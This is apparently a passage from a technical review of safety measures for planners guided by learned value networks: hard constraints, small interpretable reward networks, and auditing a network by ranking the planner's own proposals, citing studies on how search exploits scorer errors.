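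A hard constraint goes further by removing unsafe plans from consideration, but the value network can still choose badly among the remaining plans. Tests by Huang and colleagues on a real robot and by Chen, Zhang and colleagues with a cost budget support keeping safety separate from a learned reward, though neither guarantees safe motion. The 0.8% figure doesn't hold if gradient guidance pushes plans away from the training data.

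Another option is a small or structured value network. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, two layers of 32 units were enough to learn a reward close to the true one. Nuti and colleagues describe a version of their reward network that scores each moment separately and averages the results, so an auditor could trace a plan's score to particular moments. Such a network can't express a preference that depends on several moments together, such as not visiting the same room twice, unless the state records the robot's history. Small size also doesn't make a network safe. Bakshi and Bose's scorers had only two layers, and hard search still exploited them.

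The most direct evidence supports checking the network on the planner's own proposals, for example with the 100 ranked pairs Bakshi and Bose used to set the search strength. They found that the correlation between learned and true returns on those proposals predicted how a small amount of search would change the true return. In 11 of 13 settings, the predicted rate of change was within 6% of the measured rate. When they gave their cautious search rule the exact size of the scorer's errors, its choice of plans caused no loss at any of the 2,042 tested states.

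In practice, someone has to estimate that error by judging plans, so the check works only for plans that people can judge. It measures how well the network ranks one planner's candidates in the states that the auditor sampled. It doesn't show what the network rewards, and a falsely high score outside those states would go unnoticed until the planner reached it.
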